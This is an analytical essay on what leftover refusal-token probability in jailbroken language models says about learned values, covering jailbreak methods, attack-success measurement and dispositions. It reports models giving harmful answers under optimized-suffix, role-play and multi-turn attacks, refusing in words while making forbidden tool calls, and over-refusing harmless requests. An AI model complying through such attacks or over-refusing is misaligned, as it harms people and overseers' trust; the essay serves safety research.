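# What Residual Refusal Probability Reveals About Whether a Language Model Has Learned Values

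## How language models refuse, and what remains when an attack succeeds

Developers usually train chatbots to decline requests for harmful help, but attackers can often get around that training. Residual refusal probability is the probability that a chatbot's language model still gives to the opening words of a refusal when an attack has made compliance the most likely continuation. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. When the model is about to begin its reply to a request containing an attack, "Sure" has most of the probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal (as in "As an AI"), are still among the top-ranked candidates.

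Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has an "inherent awareness" of the attack. Their interpretation is a version of the suppressed-disposition reading, in which the model has a real disposition towards safety that the attack keeps from affecting its response. On the wording-habit reading, the model has only learned to open with refusal phrases in certain contexts, and the leftover probability is a trace of that habit. On the noise reading, the leftover probability carries no information about how the model responds to harm. Choosing between these readings requires some background on how a model picks its words, how it comes to refuse, and what an attack changes.

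### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vicuna-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

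The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{z_i - z_j}$, so it depends only on the gap between their logits. *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (2024) lists the leading candidates for the first token when Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, is under attack. "I" has a logit of 10.22 and a probability of 0.26, while "Sure" has a logit of 6.84 and a probability of 0.009. The gap of about 3.4 makes "I" about 29 times as likely as "Sure". The eighteen tokens listed hold about 64% of the probability, and the rest is spread thinly across thousands of others.

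Softmax gives every token a non-zero probability, however absurd the token would be in context, because an exponential is never zero. So refusal tokens, like all others, keep some probability under any attack, as Xu and colleagues report for several attacks. Any evidence here has to come from how large that probability is or how high the token ranks.

The model then picks a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the output is the same whether "Sure" had 51% of the probability or 99%. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it will sometimes produce "Sorry" instead. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the 29-to-1 ratio above becomes nearly 900 to 1, and at 2 it shrinks to about 5 to 1. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. If a system samples only from the 40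 most likely, a refusal token ranked 60th can never appear.

Sampling can change whether a model refuses, even when nobody attacks it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small chat models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests moved between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% still moved, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the model that judged the replies. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so some of the variation probably reflects uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

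In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with identical wording. Every request got at least one reply without stock refusal phrases, and for half of the requests, a stricter evaluator found at least one reply that answered the request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts.

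This is the reverse of the Vicuna example, where Xu and colleagues found leftover refusal beneath compliance. Anyone who takes the leftover "Sorry" in that example to show a hidden safety disposition has to explain why the leftover compliance here does not show a hidden harmful one.

A language model computes the next-token distribution through a series of layers (Vicuna-7B has 32). Each layer updates a vector for every token, called its hidden state, by adding a result computed from the hidden states of that token and the earlier ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get the logits. A middle layer can therefore hold information, such as whether a request is harmful, that has little or no effect on the logits. Output probabilities alone cannot show whether the hidden states contain such information.

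### How a base model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training turns it into a chat model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) distinguishes the two partly by refusal, and states that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

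That is too strong. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three open base models on harmful requests and found that Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text are one plausible source of this behaviour. Some researchers also add refusals to pretraining text deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. So part of the probability that refusal tokens keep under attack may predate the model's safety training.

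*WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual later stages as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the model sees a request $x$ with a target reply $y$, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each target token, given the request and the part of the reply that comes before. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests whose target reply is a refusal. The loss treats "Sorry" like any other token to predict. Few examples are needed: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, puts the share at about 5% of the training data for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. These examples also resemble each other. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most replies in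 the safety data they studied open with a boilerplate refusal and then give a reason, which means that a handful of opening tokens recur again and again.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety pairs in which a refusal was preferred over the reply that the fine-tuned model had given. The model's developers tried refusals written by people, then settled on refusals that the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. Safety examples can be a small part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the open model Olmo 3's recipe of 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset in that recipe supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

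The training method has a large effect on what a model refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in several ways and tested them on harmful requests, most of them disguised. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of these requests. The rate was 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and 1.2% after a form of preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning also increased refusals of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, from 6% to about 60%.

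Vicuna, the model in the opening example, was trained much more simply. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, computing the loss only on the chatbot's replies. The team describes no separate safety training stage and warned that it had not sufficiently optimized the model for safety. Vicuna therefore probably learned to refuse largely by imitating ChatGPT, so a leftover "Sorry" in this model is weaker evidence of a safety disposition than it would be in a model trained to have one.

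The simple picture of a reply that opens with either "Sure" or "Sorry" fits some newer models less well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. An unsafe answer receives no reward, while a partial answer that stays within policy can receive a substantial one, so the training no longer depends on whether the model refused. GPT-5 also writes out its reasoning before it replies. Models of this kind may decide to refuse during that reasoning, and the probabilities at the first token of the reply may only reflect that decision.

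### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, an algorithm searches for an optimized suffix, a string that makes an affirmative reply as likely as possible when added to the request. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that these suffixes also transfer to other models, including proprietary ones. The attack on Vicuna was of this type, and it acts directly on the probabilities at issue here. Since probabilities sum to one, making "Sure" more likely must make other tokens less likely, but the search does not require the probability of refusal tokens to fall to zero.

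Role-play and story attacks wrap a request in a persona or a fiction. They need no access to the model's workings, and ordinary users have written many such prompts. Multi-turn manipulation spreads the attempt over several messages. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite two real intrusions in which the attackers got past models' safeguards with role play or persistent reframing: a 2025 campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, and attacks on Mexican government agencies in early 2026. Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed through persistence, though. In *ADVERSA* (2026), four of fifteen succeeded, three of them in the first round, but fifteen conversations are too few to generalize from.

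The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under it. Where an attacker gets several attempts, researchers usually count a request as answered if any attempt succeeds. The measured rate depends heavily on how replies are judged. The simplest method, keyword matching, counts a success whenever the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared it with an evaluator, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For an optimized-suffix attack on Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 90% by keywords and 34% by the evaluator. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the averages over three models were 96% by keywords and 2.7% by the evaluator. Many of Vicuna's replies in that test only translated the request back into English.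 For persuasion-based attacks on Vicuna, the evaluator gave the higher rate, 100% compared with 92% by keywords.

Even a fairly good judge distorts the figure. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rate of 20% comes out as 26%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how such errors can bias comparisons between systems, particularly when the judge errs more on one system than on another. It adds that some "harmful" test requests are not really harmful, in which case answering them is no failure of safety.

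This matters for residual refusal because keyword lists contain phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", whose first tokens are the ones researchers count as refusal tokens. A reply can avoid all of these phrases and still give no help. Researchers therefore need to check that an attack succeeded by some measure other than wording before they ask what a leftover "Sorry" means in the attacked model.

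### Why the first tokens carry so much weight

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Once a reply begins with "Sure, here is", a refusal is unlikely to follow, because few training texts continue that way. Compliance is likewise unlikely after "Sorry, I". Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that making a model open with an affirmation is enough to produce the unwanted answer. This weakness is especially clear if safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern Qi and colleagues named shallow safety alignment.

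This is why studies of refusal so often look only at the first position. It is a convenient stand-in, but an imperfect one because "I" may begin "I cannot" or "I can". Llama 2 gave "I" a probability of 0.26, which is only an upper limit on the probability of a refusal that starts with "I". The actual probability is 0.26 times the probability that the response continues as a refusal after "I".

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) checks the shortcut by comparing the first word of a model's refusals of harmful requests with the first word of its replies to jailbroken versions that worked. The first words rarely matched for most types of jailbreak, but they matched very often for a few, and the first word cannot be used to distinguish a refusal from an answer under those attacks.

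## What would count as having learned a value

There are four possible explanations for a reply that starts with "Sorry", or for the probability that remains on "Sorry" when the reply starts with "Sure". The model may represent the request as harmful, meaning its hidden states carry information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It may simply tend to produce refusal phrases. It may have a disposition to avoid causing harm, so its replies leave out dangerous help whatever words they use. Or it may value avoiding harm, in which case that value affects many kinds of behaviour and is weighed against whatever else is at stake.

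People and machines often have one of these without the others. A con artist can represent harm, because he knows which lies will hurt people, and still not mind causing it. A clerk can recite "I'm not able to share that" with no view about what sharing it would do. A table saw that stops its blade on contact with skin has a disposition to avoid harm, but it doesn't value anyone's safety. Residual refusal probability directly measures only the tendency to produce refusal phrases, and anything more is an inference. Some researchers try to separate the representation of harm from the tendency to refuse by identifying a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction inside the model.

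### Four marks of a value

Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding what counts as having a character trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a disposition that "goes all the way down", unlike a habit such as drinking tea. Someone who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught is not an honest person, because an honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a reason in itself. Honesty also affects whom a person befriends and what they find funny. The entry therefore calls it reckless to infer a virtue from one action, or even from a series of similar actions. By the same reasoning, a hundred refusals of similar requests are not enough to infer that a model has learned a value.

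A value need not be a virtue, but this account of virtue suggests four signs that researchers can look for in a model. A model that has learned a value against causing harm would respond to likely harm rather than to wording, show the value in more than one kind of behaviour, maintain it throughout a reply, and weigh it against other aims.

The philosopher Joshua May, interviewed in UAB Reporter (2026), distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities propose testing for competence by varying both relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. To test whether refusals depend on harm rather than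 wording, one could change what an answer would enable while keeping the wording nearly constant, then change the wording while keeping the harm constant.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize moral tests for relying on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. A refusal test has the same defect if its request openly names a weapon.

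A model shows this mark of having learned a value only if the likely harm of a request changes what the model does. Correctly sorting requests into harmful and harmless is not enough, because a person who knows a rule but doesn't care about it could do that, and so could a model whose hidden states represent harm but whose replies don't depend on it.

A model that has learned a value should show it in **more than one kind of behaviour**, in what it does as well as what it says. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for tasks such as querying patient records. Tools are software functions that a model can run by writing a structured command. All six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway, and 219 such cases remained with a system prompt that stressed safety. However, Cartagena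 and Teixeira scored the words only after the tool calls had ended, and in most domains they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. In some of these cases, the model may have retrieved the data, seen that it was confidential and then declined to disclose it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner measure in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models matched versions of each request, with and without tools, and counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat. With tools, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the kind of behaviour. Some of the gap may also be ordinary instability, since Larsen found many requests that models refuse on some tries and comply with on others.

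Training on written refusals can also affect a model's actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot that fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless examples. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls fell without a drop in harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, harmful calls fell, but the rate of harmless calls also dropped to 80.7%. The effect therefore has to be tested model by model.

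If a model has learned a value against causing harm, it should be able to start complying with a request and then stop, or leave out the dangerous part, once its own reply has made the harm plain. This kind of recovery is much better evidence of a value than continued refusal after a refusing opening, because such an opening makes further refusal likely whether or not the model has the value.

Having learned a value includes weighing it against other aims. A clerk who withholds a patient's allergies from an ambulance crew is applying a rule without weighing anything. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) explains weighing with the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between prima facie duties and what a person ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, carries some weight, but a stronger duty, such as preventing a serious accident,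 can override it. What the person ought to do all things considered depends on the relative strength of these duties in the situation.

Millière argues that standard safety training does not teach models to weigh competing values. It strengthens separate tendencies to be helpful and harmless, and when a prompt sets them against each other, the model follows whichever one the wording activates more strongly. As evidence, Millière shows that DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, sometimes wrote down a safety concern and then gave the harmful answer. This is good evidence that R1 weighed the two badly, but weaker evidence that it didn't weigh them at all. People also give in to manipulation, as Millière acknowledges, and nobody concludes from this that they have no values. A better test would be whether a model refuses more often as the harm becomes more severe and less often as the benefit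 grows.

Even a model with all four marks could be like a person who behaves well only because someone is watching. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that approved outputs alone cannot establish alignment, and asks for evidence that a model's dispositions stay stable when its situation and incentives change. The marks are best treated as cumulative evidence, and a model may have each to some degree.

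### Packed glass

The suppressed-disposition reading also assumes that a thing can keep a disposition while failing to show it in the conditions that should bring it out. This is impossible on the simplest account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis. On this account, an object is disposed to do $M$ in condition $C$ if and only if it would do $M$ if $C$ occurred. A model is then disposed to refuse a harmful request only if it would refuse when someone made one. The jailbroken model answered such a request, so on this account it had no disposition for the attack to suppress.

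Most philosophers think the simple analysis fails as it stands. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a glass in protective packing that would not break if struck but is still fragile. Johnston called the packing a mask and Bird called it an antidote. Another standard example, which *Teleological Dispositions* also uses, is a poison that is disposed to kill even if the person who swallows it takes the antidote in time.

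In C. B. Martin's counterexample, a device attached to a live wire detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and cuts the current at that moment. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct electricity if touched. A fink like this device removes the disposition (or, run in reverse, adds it) just when the test begins, whereas a mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect.

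Something can also mimic a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a person who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish on hearing it struck. The dish breaks whenever something strikes it, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a chatbot whose refusals come entirely from a separate filter reliably declines, though the language model underneath may have no disposition to do so.

Whether a jailbreak is a fink or a mask depends on what the disposition to refuse consists of. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes any input, and the same model will usually refuse the plain request a minute later. If the disposition belongs to the weights, a jailbreak cannot be a fink. If it is a pattern of hidden states that forms during a particular reply, an attack that prevents the pattern from forming looks like a fink, while one that lets it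 form but blocks its effect on the output is a mask. Output probabilities alone cannot distinguish these cases.

We can check whether a packed glass is fragile by unpacking it and striking it, but the equivalent test for a jailbroken model, removing the attack from the prompt, proves very little. The wording-habit reading also predicts that the model will then refuse, since a plain harmful request is exactly the context in which the habit operates. A better test keeps the attack in the prompt and undoes its interference inside the model, or looks for effects of the disposition that the attack doesn't block. The model resembles packed glass if information about harm stays active, still pushes against helping, and produces real caution once the interference is gone. It is more like glass that was never fragile if only the phrase "I'm sorry" returns.

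Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, however, hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. By the same reasoning, a chat model is disposed to refuse harmful requests that come without an attack. Most chat models have this disposition, and it gives no reason to think that an attack suppresses anything.

Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that a person cannot have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule while their other dispositions mask it, because some of those other dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. Unlike the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking, which is outside the glass, much of what defeats refusal in a jailbreak is inside the model. It includes the model's lasting tendencies to follow instructions and to continue a text in the way it began. The attack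 supplies an external trigger but works through those tendencies. Philosophers still disagree about whether masks can be intrinsic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names several who criticize the view that they cannot. Until that is settled, "suppressed" is better supported as a claim about mechanism (a safety process is running and something stops it from affecting the output) than as a claim about what the model is disposed to do.

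Another way to handle the problem is to treat dispositions as matters of degree. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do $M$ in $C$ if it would do $M$ in a suitable proportion of the specific situations that count as $C$. A packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the other situations in which something strikes it. A model could then be more or less disposed to refuse, depending on how many harmful requests it would refuse across a range of phrasings and attacks. But it is hard to choose which situations to count and how much weight to give each. Attack success rates have the same difficulty, since they depend on which attacks researchers try. A proportion also doesn't show why the model failed in the remaining cases.

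### Four ways for a safe response to fail

Imagine a pharmacist who receives an order for a dangerous quantity of a drug and fills it. There are at least four explanations:

- **Outweighed.** The pharmacist saw the danger, but the customer's plea counted for more.
- **Masked.** The pharmacist rejected the order, but faulty software sent it through.
- **Never triggered.** The order used an unfamiliar brand name, so the pharmacist, who would normally have objected, didn't recognize the drug.
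- **Absent.** The pharmacist never considers danger and only checks orders against a list of forbidden words.

The same failures in a model should produce different patterns. If helpfulness outweighs harm avoidance, the probability left on refusal should rise with the severity of the harm. If an attack masks the disposition, internal signs of harm should remain strong even when the output gives refusal little probability. If the attack never triggers the disposition, the model has nothing to suppress, and any probability left on "Sorry" has another source. The disposition may still exist in that case, so low residual refusal probability is not evidence that a model lacks it. If the disposition is absent, the remaining refusal probability should vary with wording or by chance.

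An older and better-known distinction partly overlaps with this one. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. Competing objectives arise when a model's capabilities and safety goals conflict. Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training does not extend to a domain in which the model is capable, because pretraining covered far more kinds of text. The attacks they designed around these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those models are now dated, but the terms are still used. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis, and adds that researchers do not fully understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

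The "objectives" in competing objectives are largely the training objectives of predicting text, following instructions and being safe. They can pull a reply in different directions without the model comparing any reasons, so competing objectives need not involve outweighing. For example, Wei and colleagues count the pull of a compliant opening on the rest of the reply as a case of competing objectives, but that pull is closer to a mask than to a judgement that helping matters more. Mismatched generalization is also ambiguous. A model that answers a request in an unusual format may have a disposition that the format failed to trigger, or it may have learned nothing that could apply to that format. An attack's success cannot show whether the model weighed reasons in the first case or had a relevant disposition in the second.

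### Whether models can have values at all

Some philosophers would object to attributing values to language models at all. Millière notes that having moral values might require beliefs, desires, intentions, agency or self-awareness, which current language models plausibly lack, and so defines alignment in terms of behaviour alone. Zare, writing mainly about emotion, accepts that models have internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what they do, but thinks character also requires a continuing history, a model of oneself that ties that history to lasting values, and a body-like process of self-regulation that gives the system something at stake. A chatbot that answers one prompt and keeps no memory of it has little of this.

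The functional reply is that values consist in what a system is disposed to do, so a model can have them without an inner life. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the general view, dispositionalism, on which believing or desiring something means having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, but the popular "narrow" versions do not. The paper concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost every theory it considers. This conclusion does not automatically cover a bare chatbot, because language agents are language models with added memory, planning and the ability to act.

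Functional definitions can also be too easy to satisfy. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" reflected in its judgements across contexts, and studies them with large social surveys. But survey answers are only one kind of behaviour, and a person who knows the rule and does not care about it can still give all the right answers.

Meeting the four marks takes more than survey answers, but it doesn't require consciousness or a life history. Anyone who dislikes the word "value" can replace it with "a disposition to avoid harm that has the four marks" without changing any prediction. However, the reply doesn't answer findings like those of Oh and Demberg. If a model's apparent preference reverses when the answer options get new labels, the model has no stable disposition to call a value under any definition, functional or otherwise.

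### What each reading predicts

The table below shows what each of the three readings predicts about residual refusal probability. The suppressed-disposition column assumes that the model recognized the harm, because a disposition that the request never triggered would leave no trace. This assumption matters most for requests in other languages, where researchers need to check that the model understood the request before concluding anything from a missing refusal. The comparison with base models can be evidence against the noise reading, but it does little to distinguish a disposition from a habit, since safety training could have added either. A model can also have both a disposition and a habit, and different attacks may call for different readings.

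| Test | Suppressed disposition | Wording habit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched harmless prompts** (same attack, similar wording, no real harm) | Clearly less residual refusal than for harmful prompts; more as the harm gets worse | About as much as for harmful prompts if the wording sounds equally alarming | No consistent difference |
| **Base models** (same prompt, before safety training) | Less residual refusal, and a weaker link to harm | Less residual refusal, except where pretraining text contained similar refusals | No harm-related difference between base and chat model |
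| **Later tokens** | Refusals, warnings or omissions become likelier as the reply makes the harm plain | Refusal tokens matter at the opening and fade after a compliant start | No pattern related to harmful content |
| **Other languages** | Similar effects wherever the model understands the request, in that language's own refusal words | Effects mainly in languages and phrasings that resemble the refusal training data | Variation unrelated to harm |
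| **Non-verbal ways of declining** (making no tool call, choosing a safer one, leaving out a dangerous step) | More common when residual refusal is high | Little connection with residual refusal | No connection |
| **Internal interventions** | Undoing the attack's interference restores caution in words and actions, without refusals of harmless requests | Interventions bring back refusal phrases, often for harmless requests too, with little effect on actions | Changes to residual refusal affect safety no more than random changes of the same size |

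## Measuring residual refusal probability and telling it from noise

Most of the predictions in the table above compare residual refusal probability across prompts or models, so testing them requires measuring that probability for each prompt. Researchers calculate it in several ways, which can give different results for the same prompt. They also need a baseline to compare it with, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability.

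### Measures at the first token

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal. If $\mathcal{R}$ is this set of refusal tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ at the start of the reply, then

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

They then take the log-odds,

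$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

which is zero when refusal tokens hold half of the probability and negative when they hold less. Log-odds make small values easier to compare. A fall from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the sum, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.3.

This measure began as a way to estimate, without generating the whole reply, whether a model will refuse a plain request. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, the only token counted as a sign of refusal is "I", the first token of "I cannot". That is enough to separate harmful plain requests from harmless ones in Gemma 2B. The measure is riskier to rely on under attack, because a jailbroken model may also use "I" to speak as a character in a story.

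Another measure is the rank of the most probable refusal token. Xu and colleagues, for example, observed that "Sorry" stays among Vicuna's top candidates. Rank is easy to read but doesn't show how probable a token is, so a token in third place could have a probability of 20% or 0.01%.

The refusal–affirmation gap compares the strongest refusal token with the strongest affirmative token, such as "Sure":

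$$g = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} z_r - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} z_a$$

Here $z$ is a logit and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of affirmative tokens. Li and Liu (2025) found in *Logit-Gap Steering* that safety training widens this gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts across three model families.

Suppose a model under attack has only four possible first tokens, with logits of 10 for "Sure", 8 for "Here", 6 for "I" and 5 for "Sorry". Subtracting 10 from each logit and taking exponentials gives 1, 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007, which add up to 1.160. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 86.2%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.6%. The amount of residual refusal then depends on whether "I" counts as a refusal token:

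| Measure | "I" counts | "I" does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Summed probability | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Log-odds | −3.8 | −5.1 |
| Rank of best refusal token | 3rd | 4th |
| Refusal–affirmation gap | −4 | −5 |

Neither column is right if only some replies that start with "I" are refusals. If a quarter of them are, the correct total is 0.6% plus a quarter of 1.6%, or about 1.0%. Finding that fraction requires sampling many continuations from "I" and reading them.

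Some measures can also change while others stay the same. Adding a fifth token, "Certainly", with a logit of 10 lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.58% to 0.31% and its rank from fourth to fifth, but leaves the logit gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" at −5. A drop in summed probability may therefore mean that an attack has weakened refusal, or only that the model has gained another way to agree.

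All of these measures describe the opening of a reply, and a model can open with a refusal and still produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-writing model on harmful examples, then sorted 110 harmful requests by the refusal probability at the first token. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 requests, and for 22 of them the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. It did the same for 52 of the 68 requests between 0.6 and 0.9. The fine-tuning had damaged this model, so an intact chat model would probably keep to its refusals more often.

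A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe a version of Gemma 7B, altered to stop it refusing, that answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a harmless recipe based on baking soda. A measure of refusal tokens would count that reply as unsafe.

### The same attack with a harmless request

An even spread over the vocabulary is a poor baseline for judging whether residual refusal probability is high. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so an even share is about 0.003% per token, and 0.6% on "Sorry" is nearly 200 times that. But "Sorry" and "I" are ordinary ways to begin a reply to almost anything, so their probabilities would exceed an even share even if the model ignored harm completely.

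A better baseline is a harmless request in the same attack format, with the same suffix, story or earlier conversation around it. If "Sorry" gets 0.6% on the harmful request and 0.5% on the harmless one, the leftover probability is poor evidence of a response to harm. If the harmless request gives 0.02%, the evidence is much better. Subtracting one log-odds from the other puts both cases on one scale:

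$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P_{\text{refusal}}(\text{harmful}) - \operatorname{logit} P_{\text{refusal}}(\text{harmless})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} P$ is the log-odds defined above. The difference is 0.18 in the first case and 3.4 in the second, which means that harm multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.2 or by 30.

The harmless request should resemble the harmful one in wording as well as format. Kim and Kim found that training on refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A model trained this way may give "Sorry" more probability whenever a request contains a word like "shoot", even in a question about where to shoot a good photo. If the harmless baseline contains only recipes and grammar exercises, that increase will look like sensitivity to harm.

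XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, helps with this problem because its safe prompts sound dangerous. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) uses the safe prompts to control for how a request sounds. A thorough test of residual refusal would run the same attack on three kinds of request: harmful ones, harmless ones that sound alarming, and harmless ones that sound ordinary. Comparing the two harmless kinds would show whether alarming wording alone raises residual refusal.

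One pair of prompts is never enough, because models vary for reasons unrelated to harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studies base models pretrained in separate runs on the same data recipe, each then chat-trained four times with different random seeds. Models from different pretraining runs refuse different prompts. One model's residual refusal on one prompt is therefore partly an accident of training. A difference is good evidence against noise only if it holds over many prompts, and preferably over several training runs.

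### Tracking refusal through a reply

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used baselines of this kind and tracked refusal and compliance scores beyond the first token. They attacked four small open chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) in three ways: with an optimized suffix, a story template, and a conversation that made the topic seem normal before the harmful request. They tested 60 harmful requests on each of the twelve combinations of model and attack, for a total of 720 generations. The models also answered 720 harmless requests in the same attack formats. A safety classifier judged 285 of the 720 attacks (39.6%) successful.

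At each step $t$ of a reply, Park and colleagues calculated a margin between compliance and refusal:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{cmp}}(t)$ is the average of the ten highest logits among tokens from a list of compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". The refusal term $\mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same average for a list that includes "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". A positive margin favours compliance, and $S_0$ is the margin before the reply begins.

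They then measured how well the margin separates successful attacks from failed ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher margin than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the first five tokens, the margin had an AUC of 0.771. The step at which the margin first turned negative did slightly better, at 0.784, and a classifier trained on thirteen features of the margin reached 0.826. Searching the finished reply for refusal phrases gave 0.748, which is not clearly worse than the five-token average.

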